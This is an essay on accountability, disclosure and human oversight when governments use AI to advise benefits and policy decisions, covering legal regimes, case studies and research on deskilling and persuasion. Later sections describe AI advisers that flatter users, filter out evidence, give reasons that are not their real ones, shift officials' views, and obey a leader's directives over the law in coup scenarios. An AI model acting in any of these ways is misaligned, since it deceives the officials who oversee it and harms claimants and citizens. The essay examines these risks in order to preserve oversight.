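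A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and the total cost has run to billions of euros. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

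### A division of duties

In both countries, the most damaging choices came long before any official opened a file. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a reviewer at the end of the process cannot correct priorities that others have built into a system. Santoro wants legislatures to set basic limits, agencies to turn these into rules for each use, and vendors to show their systems follow the rules before winning a contract.

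In the division below, each party is responsible for errors in the choices it controls, and the agency also owes the claimant a remedy no matter who was at fault.

| Party | Duties | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test the system on the agency's past cases, disclose known faults and announce every change | Pays for corrections and can lose the contract |
| Agency | Give officials enough time and evidence, look for patterns of error, and repay anyone wrongly refused | Its head answers to the legislature and can lose the post |
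| Minister | Set the policy in writing, including how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, and show colleagues the legal advice | Answers to the legislature and can lose office |
| Signing official | Check what the available time and evidence allow, and refuse to sign when in doubt | Receives training, or discipline for carelessness or dishonesty |

In a US state such as Nevada, the governor and the governor's appointees would take on the minister's duties. The official's duty is deliberately narrow because making her answer for everything she signs would recreate the moral crumple zone and give her good reason to agree with the AI whenever that seemed safer.

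### One wrongly refused claim

Suppose a Nevada claimant left her job to care for a sick child and sent in a doctor's letter. The AI's draft says she provided no medical evidence, and the referee signs it after ten minutes. Two months later, someone finds the letter in the file. The agency should immediately pay the missing benefit and any costs the delay caused, such as late fees on her rent. Only then does it need to work out who was at fault:

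- If the software could not read scanned letters, the vendor pays for the error and for a search of every other refusal since the fault began.
- If the vendor had reported this fault and the agency had not told its referees, the agency bears the cost.
- If written policy told referees to disregard such letters, the minister has to defend or change the policy.
- If the claimant mentioned the letter at her hearing and the referee had time to look for it but didn't, the referee answers for that.

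More than one of these may be true. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring each party's responsibility by how much its action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose 2% of claims with a doctor's letter normally end in a wrongful refusal. The software fault raises this to 10%, and the agency's ten-minute limit raises it to 40%. The referee then makes the wrongful refusal certain by signing the draft. Of the 98-percentage-point rise, the vendor contributed 8, the agency 30 and the referee 60. She therefore gets 61% of the responsibility, even though two in five of her colleagues would have made the same mistake.

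Across 1,000 such claims, wrongful refusals rise from 20 to 400, and the software fault and the time limit explain the whole increase. An investigator who studies only one file will tend to blame a careless official and miss the bad system. The agency should look at both the individual file and the wider pattern before it disciplines anyone.

The measure assigns no share of responsibility to chance, on the grounds that only people can be responsible. An agency should likewise assign none to the AI, because nobody would have to answer for the AI's share.

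### Does shared responsibility leave nobody responsible?

The obvious objection is that four responsible parties will blame one another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. Her examples, as Elish recounts, include the Therac-25, where the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals. The Dutch scandal also supports the objection, because the committee blamed almost every branch of the state and the prime minister kept his job.

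When people share blame, the greater danger is that it reaches the wrong person, because experiments do not show that it disappears. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, blaming the algorithm did not reduce the blame placed on the judge. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found that people punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more when the spokesperson announced an unfair decision and blame could be shifted. In the Zurich experiment, total punishment stayed about the same but fell mainly on the delegate.

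The law already has a way to protect victims from this kind of dispute. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then pursue the others for their shares. The agency's duty to pay first works similarly, since the agency would compensate the claimant even if it and the vendor argued for years.

But compensation does not make a senior person answer for the policy. Naming one responsible person would be simpler, and the agency's head is a better choice than the referee because the head can change the software, the staffing and the contract. But an agency head can't answer for a policy that the minister insisted on. A signed ministerial approval with the legal advice attached would make it harder for either to claim ignorance. Someone would still have to demand the document, and Australia's royal commission began only after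 the opposition won the 2022 election.

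## Disclosing the advice and letting people challenge it

An agency usually finds out about a wrong decision because someone harmed by it complains. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight focuses more on the professional who uses the AI than on whether the person affected can question the decision. That person's ability to question it depends first on knowing that an AI was involved.

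In the Nevada case, the AI missed the claimant's doctor's letter. If the referee tells the claimant that an AI drafted the ruling, attaches the draft and reports agreeing with its finding of no medical evidence, she can suspect that the software never read the scanned letter. If the referee instead signs the same text as a personal work, she will probably assume that a person read the letter and was unconvinced, and she may spend her appeal arguing about how ill her child was.

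| What the claimant might challenge | If the official discloses the advice | If the official presents it as her own |
|---|---|---|
| The official's reasons | She can ask why the official agreed with the AI | She can attack the written reasons, but they may not explain the outcome |
| The AI's inputs | She can check which documents the AI received | She can correct a mistake only if it shows in the ruling |
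| The model | She can ask for its error rate and look for similar cases | She has no reason to ask |
| The choice to use AI | She can argue that the law forbids it or that her claim was unsuitable | She does not know that anyone made this choice |

Disclosure lets her ask these questions, but the law determines whether the agency has to answer, whatever philosophers say officials owe her. European and British data protection law gives her the strongest rights when no human really made the decision, so her rights depend heavily on how courts and regulators test whether one did.

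### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. Benefits agencies would normally need an authorising law, which must contain suitable safeguards. Regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token review, so Article 22 still applies if an official rubber-stamps every score.

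The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the agency gave her only general information and said the details were secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

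The Court gave two main reasons. First, the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Second, people would otherwise lose their right to an explanation. According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, if the lender alone were treated as making a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally lacks the information.

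The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that receives fraud scores from the tax authority. If its staff stop payment in almost every case with a high score, the score may legally be the decision, even though an official signs each letter. But the Court did not say how often staff must follow a score before they count as drawing "strongly" on it. To show that its staff make the decisions, an agency would need better evidence than its override rate, such as how often staff catch errors planted as a test.

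Rijo reports that the Court clarified in February 2025 that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to the person. If the organisation considers them a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. The Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls this the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for a ruling that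 is still not final. A family without unemployment pay needs a much faster remedy. The case was also simpler than one about an official who signs whatever the AI drafts, because the regulator found that no human was involved.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the change would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the group welcomed an early compromise text from member governments that appeared to drop the rewrite. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final law still had to wait for the European Parliament's position. The original Article 22 therefore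 remained in force in late 2026.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that wanted an AI alone to decide disability claims would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis that also met a test of substantial public interest.

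The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A referee who signed every draft unread would have had that opportunity, so her decisions would count as human under this test, even though they would count as automated under the general one.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to set a demanding standard, such as a minimum amount of evidence that the official must read. They could instead declare a quick sign-off meaningful, which would remove claimants' safeguards without changing what officials do.

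The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to a recruitment tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

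This means one official using one tool can make human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others. Because auditors look for overpayments, a benefits office might examine every claim the AI recommends paying but sign the refusals unread. The refused claimants would then be entitled to the safeguards, but the agency could identify those claimants only if it recorded how officials handled each file.

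The ICO found that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were often making them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the regulator does not count designing the system as human involvement, because it happens before any real case arises. These interpretations are not final. The ICO published its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

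Both the European and British rules give agencies an incentive to have an official sign. An agency that openly lets an AI decide has to offer a human review, but if an official signs, the agency can argue that the special safeguards do not apply. To challenge that, the claimant needs evidence about how the official worked, which only the agency has. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that public bodies often have separate duties of transparency and review, so the claimant would still have some rights. An agency could avoid the dispute by giving everyone the four safeguards whether or not an official signed, and it would then gain nothing from pretending that a person decided.

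### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on the system's output), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

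These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that buys an AI in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before Article 14 applies.

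Even then, compliance with Article 14 will not show whether an official actually decided a particular claim. An agency could buy a system that lets staff override it but give them no time to do so. The Act's Article 86 will be more useful to claimants because it entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role when an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly harms them. Unlike Article 22, it does not depend on the absence of a human decision-maker, so it would still apply if an official signed the decision. But it covers only systems the Act defines as high-risk, so claimants may not be able to use it before the postponed rules begin.

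### A secret score with warnings

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and *State v. Loomis* shows how little a person may learn even when a court openly says it used an algorithm. Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the vendor kept their formula secret.

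In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the score's inputs, which were public records and his own answers to the questionnaire. It barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and told them to explain which other factors supported the sentence. It also required written warnings on reports containing a COMPAS score, including that the method was secret, that the tool had not been validated for Wisconsin's population and that some studies suggested it might rate minority defendants too harshly.

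Loomis could therefore contest the inputs and the judge's reasons but not the model. The warnings are a poor substitute for being able to challenge the model, because a judge who learns that a score may be biased still does not know how much to discount it. They may also make the judge think the problem has been dealt with. A judge who must give other reasons for the sentence can usually find them, however much the score influenced it.

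Idaho cut support for disabled adults using a formula that it called a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose the formula, and the claimants' experts found serious errors in the data and statistics, which no claimant could have found by checking her own file. In 2016 the court held that the system violated the right to due process. Where a vendor does have real secrets, Caputo suggests letting the court and the challenger's experts see the material in confidence. This resembles the EU's rule, and it would have let Loomis test the formula used in his case without making it public.

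### What honesty costs the official

An official who discloses AI advice can lose people's trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which participants judged people or firms that did or did not disclose using AI for the same work. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by about 16%, investors' trust in a fund that used it in advertising by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%. Several gentler wordings did not remove the effect, but it was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought the AI was accurate.

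None of these people were officials refusing a benefit, but a similar result from medicine is closer to the case of an AI advising through a human. In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told it came from a doctor using AI than when told it came from a doctor alone.

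People also expect this reaction. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 participants and found that observers thought workers who used AI were lazier and less competent than those who used other help. In one experiment, people who imagined using AI at work expected to be judged this way and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it.

An official who cares about her reputation may therefore keep quiet. Suppose that disclosing the advice costs her *D* in trust, that being found out costs *E*, and that the chance of being found out is *c*. Concealment pays if

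*cE* < *D*

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it, so *E* is larger than *D*. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24, an official loses less trust on average by concealing the advice unless the chance of exposure, *c*, is above two-thirds. In a benefits office that keeps no logs, that chance is probably close to zero. An agency can raise *c* by logging every query and auditing a sample of them.

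### The case for mandatory disclosure

If disclosure is voluntary, officials who disclose AI advice seem less trustworthy than colleagues who conceal the same advice. A duty to disclose removes the advantage of concealment. It also protects claimants who would never think to ask about the advice, and lets lawyers and journalists compare cases and notice a fault that no single claimant could see.

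Requiring disclosure will not eliminate the loss of trust, because Schilke and Reimann found a similar effect when disclosure was compulsory. It may also lead officials to avoid AI that would have improved their decisions, as good suggestions did for the Los Angeles caseworkers. An agency can reduce this risk by making the AI part of the standard procedure, so that using it does not look like one official's shortcut.

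Another objection is that lower trust will produce more appeals. If an agency issues 10,000 refusals and the share of people who appeal rises from 10% to 15%, it has 500 more appeals to hear. The extra appeals are a burden if the refusals were right, but useful if people with good claims had been giving up. Caputo expects good individual explanations to steer appeals towards real mistakes, but nobody has yet shown that this would offset the extra volume.

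If claimants trust a ruling only because they think the referee wrote it, the agency may also not be entitled to the trust it would lose by disclosing the AI's role. The experiments compared identical work, so they show that people penalise AI use even when quality is the same, but not how much trust a signing official deserves.

A vague notice such as "we may use AI to help process your claim" would have much of this drawback and tell the claimant almost nothing. The referee in the example could instead write: "An AI drafted the findings on medical evidence from the 14 documents listed below. I changed the date in the second finding and agreed with the rest." A claimant who had sent 15 documents would see at once that one was missing from the list.

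### A record that someone can use

The quality of such a notice depends on the record used to write it. The agency's software can automatically save every item below except the last, which officials need to write.

| What the agency keeps | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| The question and any standing instructions | Whether the official or agency steered the answer, for instance by asking only for grounds to refuse |
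| The documents the AI received | Whether the doctor's letter was there and readable |
| Every full answer, including those the official discarded | Whether the official chose the most convenient of several |
| The model version, settings and date | Whether a known fault or a recent update affected the case |
| What the official changed and why | Whether she applied her own judgement |

The agency must store the answer as well as the question, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next day, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version the official used by the time of the appeal. It must also record the whole exchange in sequence. If the official first asked whether the claim was valid, was told that it was, and then asked for the best arguments against it, the last answer alone would look like independent advice to refuse the claim.

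A full answer can still mislead, because the AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones and the evidence it cites may not exist. Caputo proposes checking each citation against the file and testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If an AI says it refused the claim because it lacked a doctor's letter, an examiner can add a letter and run the case again. If the AI still refuses, the missing letter was not the real reason, and a claimant who sent one would have wasted her appeal.

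### Caputo's expanded administrative record

These records cover one case, but the "Model and System Dossier", an expanded administrative record that Caputo proposed in 2026, would document the AI system itself. An agency would have to compile one whenever it adopted an AI that it would rely on to make rules or decide cases, with more detail where the stakes were higher. US federal agencies already use AI at scale, reporting 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory and classing 445 of them as high-impact.

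The dossier would describe the AI's task, its data and its measured accuracy, including for different groups of people. It would record attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it, every significant change and the official responsible. It would list what the vendor refuses to disclose and why. It would also include a question about whether human reviewers have discretion and actually use it, which an agency could answer with results from tests with planted errors.

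Anyone challenging a decision could point to a gap in the dossier, such as a fault the agency knew about and ignored. In return, if an agency met the auditing standards, with independent verification, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable unless the challenger found a specific flaw. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". It would give agencies a reason to test their systems, and judges could check whether an audit took place without understanding neural networks.

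The presumption could work badly for an individual. Suppose an audit correctly finds that an AI is right in 97% of claims. If a court gives that finding too much weight, a claimant among the other 3% will have a harder case to make. The court should therefore treat the dossier as evidence about the system and use the case record to decide what happened to her. Most claimants will also lack the skill to read a technical file. Caputo suggests that the agency's own AI could explain the decision, the deadlines and the evidence that would help an appeal. That would be useful, but an agency has an interest in discouraging appeals, so someone independent should test the explanations.

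If a challenge succeeds, the court has to choose a remedy. Cancelling every decision the AI influenced could leave thousands of people who were correctly paid waiting for a new ruling. Caputo would often send the matter back to the agency while its decisions stayed in force, but accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the AI has systematically refused eligible people. A searchable case record makes a narrower remedy possible. For example, if the fault concerned scanned letters, the agency could find and reopen only the files that contained one.

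### Asking for a minister's chatbot logs

Claimants can use data protection law to ask for records about themselves. Voters who want to know what an AI told a minister need freedom of information law, which gives the public access to official records. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used this law to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. His department first refused a broader request, then released the conversations when the magazine limited its request to his official work.

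Later that year, reporters in Washington State used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. The logs showed that staff used the chatbot for work such as policy documents and replies to residents, who had no way to tell that the replies were AI-assisted. Together, the requests established that a conversation with a chatbot can be an official record, like an email. The public may still be denied access to it, because most public records laws exempt some internal advice and policy discussions.

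A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a minister who expects to read her questions to an AI in a newspaper may stop asking basic ones, or ask them on a private phone. Officials have long made the same argument about advice from civil servants. It is stronger for a minister exploring options than for an official deciding a claim, because the person affected by the claim needs to see the exchange in order to appeal. A government could give claimants their own records at once and publish ministers' exchanges after it announces the policy. An independent regulator could rule on any request for a longer delay.

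When the logs are released matters less than whether they exist. British freedom of information law covers official business on private accounts, but a request cannot recover a conversation that the minister deleted or the chatbot never saved. Governments would have to require ministers to use accounts that store official exchanges automatically, and to copy official exchanges held elsewhere into the same record before anyone requests them.

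## Keeping officials able to refuse a more capable adviser

To refuse advice, an official needs some knowledge that did not come from the adviser and the skill to use it. A more capable AI can erode both, so that real authority moves to whatever prepares the decision while the official keeps formal authority under the same law. Logs can show the public what an AI told a minister, but they do not make the minister better able to refuse that advice.

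### How the emperor's secretaries came to govern

Chinese emperors had the final say over everything, but no emperor could read every report from such a large country. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu describes three ways the people who handled the emperor's papers gained control, and matches each with a feature of AI advice.

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some agreed with Zhao, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted the last group. All the officials had known it was a deer, but now they also knew that Zhao punished people who contradicted him, so the emperor could no longer check what Zhao told him by asking someone else.

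Niu compares this with the way developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them. A minister who asks whether her plan will work may then get a yes that looks like independent analysis. The comparison is loose, because Zhao punished honesty to serve his own ambitions. A flattering AI tells the minister what she wants to hear, so she still gets the policy she wanted but chooses it on worse information.

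After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to reach their generals faster than the civil service allowed, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. In time the emperors lost control of the post, and the eunuchs decided which reports they read first. The eunuchs could then influence decisions without forging anything. For example, news of a famine could not affect an emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if he read it afterward.

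Many AI systems filter documents in a similar way. They search a collection, score each document for its similarity to the question, and pass only the highest-scoring few to the model that writes the answer. If the system selects 20 rulings and the one that would help the claimant ranks 21st, the referee never learns that it exists.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor to keep power for himself. His successors came to rely on secretaries, who attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write something else. Writing something else took far longer, so he usually approved the slip. An AI's finished draft is likewise quicker to approve than to replace. The Ming case also suggests that denying an AI a title may not limit its power, since the chancellor's power passed to the people who took over his work.

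Three chosen episodes can show how an adviser takes control, but not how often it happens. Niu also uses data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024 to test a related idea, that digital administration absorbs failures before anyone outside notices. If it does, countries with more online services should be less likely to appear in a public database of AI incidents. The data fit this prediction. When a country's score on the United Nations index of online services rose by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded incident in the following year was about 10 percentage points lower.

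This is weak support because the estimate comes from 80 observations and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Another version of the test meets that standard but can use only six of the countries. More importantly, the database covers AI failures of all kinds, including those of private companies, and doesn't record whether officials control their advisers. Niu accepts that a government that prevented failures would have as few recorded failures as one that hid them. In Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, harm built up for years in highly digital states, but both cases are well known because they went wrong.

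### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. In a Polish study published in 2025, 19 experienced doctors started using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without the AI, before and after it was introduced. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. According to Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame.

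A fall of a fifth within a few months would be alarming, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Critics pointed out that the clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as an established effect.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

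| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Between the first period and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The inexperienced group also gained more than a year of ordinary practice during the trial, which might have hidden some of the loss.

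Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people stop using AI. That would not help a benefits office much, because a referee who reviews AI drafts every week keeps using AI, as the Polish doctors did.

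The Norwegian figures also give little reason to expect that AI will train its own supervisors. The beginners found more growths while the AI was pointing them out, but they showed no significant lasting gain. A referee who joins an office after the AI arrives may never learn to write a ruling from the file alone, and nobody would record a loss of skill because she never had it.

### Whether the adviser can change what officials want

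Even a skilled, attentive official can come to share the AI's view of what is fair. In a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, about 300 Americans played a mayor dividing money among city services and discussed the choice with an AI. Some unknowingly used a model with a liberal or conservative slant, and their budgets moved towards the model's politics even when they supported the other party.

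In larger experiments reported in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those it tested and xAI's Grok the least.

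It is less clear that persuasion grows with general capability. In three experiments with almost 77,000 people, also published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and that instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than the model's size. This is fairly good news for an agency, which can ask how a vendor trained its model and can control the instructions itself. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

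Warnings help, but they can also lead people to reject good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. The researchers chose questions on which the participant disagreed with most economists, and told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Warning participants about political bias made them harder to persuade, even though the advice was probably sound. An agency that told its officials to distrust the AI's politics might likewise make them more independent but their decisions worse.

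None of these experiments tested officials at work. Most measured opinions straight after a short conversation, whereas a referee reads drafts from the same adviser for years. Suppose the AI is slightly strict about what counts as good cause for leaving a job, and this gradually shifts referees' own views enough to change 2% of rulings. Over 10,000 such claims, 200 people would lose their benefit. Tests with planted errors would not reveal this, because the referees would sincerely agree with every refusal.

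### Control that fades while the offices remain

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of worry from single officials to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies depend on people. A state, for example, needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. The paper argues that those reasons weaken as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.

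Each replacement can be sensible on its own. An agency that keeps slow human referees looks wasteful beside one that doesn't, and a minister who ignores good AI advice gets worse results than her rivals. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to resist losing it in others. People who no longer earn wages have less influence over politics, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may not notice what has changed. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Elections and ministries would continue, and humans would, in the paper's words, "nominally maintain sovereignty", but the institutions would stop responding to what people want.

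The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose control. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners receive the income from AI, and officials can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose power. They would have every reason to prevent it. On this view, a few people would probably end up with most of the power. The author, who calls the essay rough, guesses that all humans losing control despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

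This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it would not reassure someone claiming unemployment pay. She has lost her influence over the state whether it answers to nobody or to a dozen executives and politicians.

The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. People are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over to a well-meaning and more capable AI could be a serious mistake. Raz's account of authority supports this view. But it is hard to know whether an AI is well-meaning, and harder for people who have lost the ability to check its work. The essay's third point is that slow problems leave time to respond. That is true only if people can see the problems, and Niu's quiet record is a reason to doubt that they can.

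Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument describes how each loss of control leads to the next but leaves out resistance, such as the strikes, protests and political movements that have often followed new technologies. People react to what they think a technology will do, sometimes long before it does it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may decline to walk through. The British participants who wanted less government AI after reading about its risks fit this account, but they had been told the risks, whereas Robodebt's victims each had only a debt letter to go on.

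### A government staffed by loyal machines

Another danger is that the AI obeys one person perfectly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators need soldiers and clerks willing to carry out their orders. AI could remove that need. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch and instructs it to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that they are lawful. When officials resign in protest, the AI does their work.

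The report assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, thinks much of what it describes was already possible. A US president nominally directs nearly three million federal employees, but has never been able to know what most of them are doing. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction about Dwight Eisenhower's presidency: "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." An AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never thought about. In early 2025, Rozenshtein says, the Trump administration used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation.

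Rozenshtein concludes that bureaucratic slack and expert dissent may protect people from tyranny. The obvious democratic objection is that voters elect a government to carry out its programme, and nobody elected the clerks who delay it. Slack also protects bad habits. Human staff are an unreliable check, too. Lawyers and advisers objected to Robodebt and to the Dutch repayment demands, but both went ahead for years. Still, their written warnings later allowed investigators to show what their superiors had known. An AI that never objected would leave no such warnings.

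The check gets stronger with the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Suppose a minister wants an agency to refuse valid claims unlawfully, and each official has a 5% chance of refusing to go along or telling a journalist. If one official signs for the whole system, the minister succeeds 95% of the time. If 100 officials each sign a share of the rulings and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is

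1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

A real office would fall short of this figure, because officials who fear the same minister, or read the same AI's account of the law, tend to give in together. One objector would also directly stop only about 1% of the rulings, but the minister could no longer count on secrecy.

A government that wants AI to advise through people therefore has to decide how many people to use. One senior official who approves the output of 1,000 AI agents counts as a human intermediary here, and so does each of 100 referees who sign their own cases. The single official costs less and is easier to hold responsible. But a leader can much more easily replace her with someone obedient, and she has no colleagues who might expose her by deciding similar cases differently.

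An agency could keep 100 referees without letting them all override the AI at will, a power that does more harm as the AI improves. It could let any referee refuse to sign, with the file and her reasons then going automatically to an independent tribunal. She could block an order she thought unlawful, but could not replace it with a mistaken decision of her own.

### Rival advisers

The simplest defence against a dominant adviser is a second adviser. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company or faction controls all of it. Having more than one model could also help a referee who has no time to check every draft, because she could concentrate on the cases where two models disagree.

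Suppose each of two models is wrong on 300 of 10,000 claims, and half of each model's errors are shared. They will disagree on 300 claims, and one model will be right on each. If referees study those claims and choose correctly 80% of the time, the agency ends up with 210 errors instead of 300. If the disputed claims are so hard that referees are right only half the time, the agency still ends up with 300 errors. Either way, it pays for a second system and perhaps 300 hours of careful reading.

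This remedy depends on how many errors the models share, which may be many given their similar training data. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, warns that they may also inherit the same framing of the problem. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The remedy may therefore become less effective as the advisers improve.

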